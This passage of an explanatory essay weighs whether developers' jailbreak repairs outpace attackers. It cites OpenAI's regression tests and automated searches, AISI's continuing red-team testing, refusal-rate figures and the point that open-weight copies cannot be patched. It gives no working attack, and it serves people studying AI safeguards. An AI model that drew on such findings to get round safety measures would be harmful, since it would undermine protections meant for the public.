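Optimists don't expect developers to block every jailbreak, but they think *A* can keep rising because repairs accumulate. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It kept the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing as regression tests for GPT-6 Astra, ran new automated attacks to check for others, and has a team ready to respond to new findings at any hour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by almost four fifths, though on a test that OpenAI designed and ran itself.

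Developers also have resources that few attackers can match. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and said that the search would continue after release. AISI also tests OpenAI's biological safeguards on a continuing basis, not only before launches, under a collaboration that began in 2025. When such testers report a jailbreak, the detection stage takes almost no time.

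Some evidence suggests that this work helps. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours in AISI's tests came after several companies had added layers of protection and worked harder to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. AISI adds that even a temporary delay can be valuable. Strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

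Sceptics point out that the buffer is temporary. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so less careful developers will eventually offer the same ability. The feedback loop protects only systems that a developer still controls, and if these developers release an open-weight model, nobody can patch the copies that people have downloaded. In the formula, *D* then has no limit, and exposure approaches 100 per cent.

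Better models will not solve the problem by themselves either. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Protection depended mostly on how much effort the developer put in. Optimists can take this as proof that effort works, but sceptics can take it to mean that a company under commercial pressure can neglect its defences while its models keep improving, and that attackers will benefit from those improvements too.

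The two sides disagree mainly about whether each repair adds more difficulty to the next attack than automation removes. Testing this would require the same attackers to return after every repair, while the developer records *D* and the attackers record *A*. The pre-release testing of GPT-5.6 came fairly close to this. According to the security company Penligent, the model's system card reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

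Yet FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of public techniques on this same model and found nothing. The two results are compatible. OpenAI seems to have blocked the known techniques well enough to stop an attacker who relies on them, but experts who can invent new ones may still find the next jailbreak faster than the company can fix the last.
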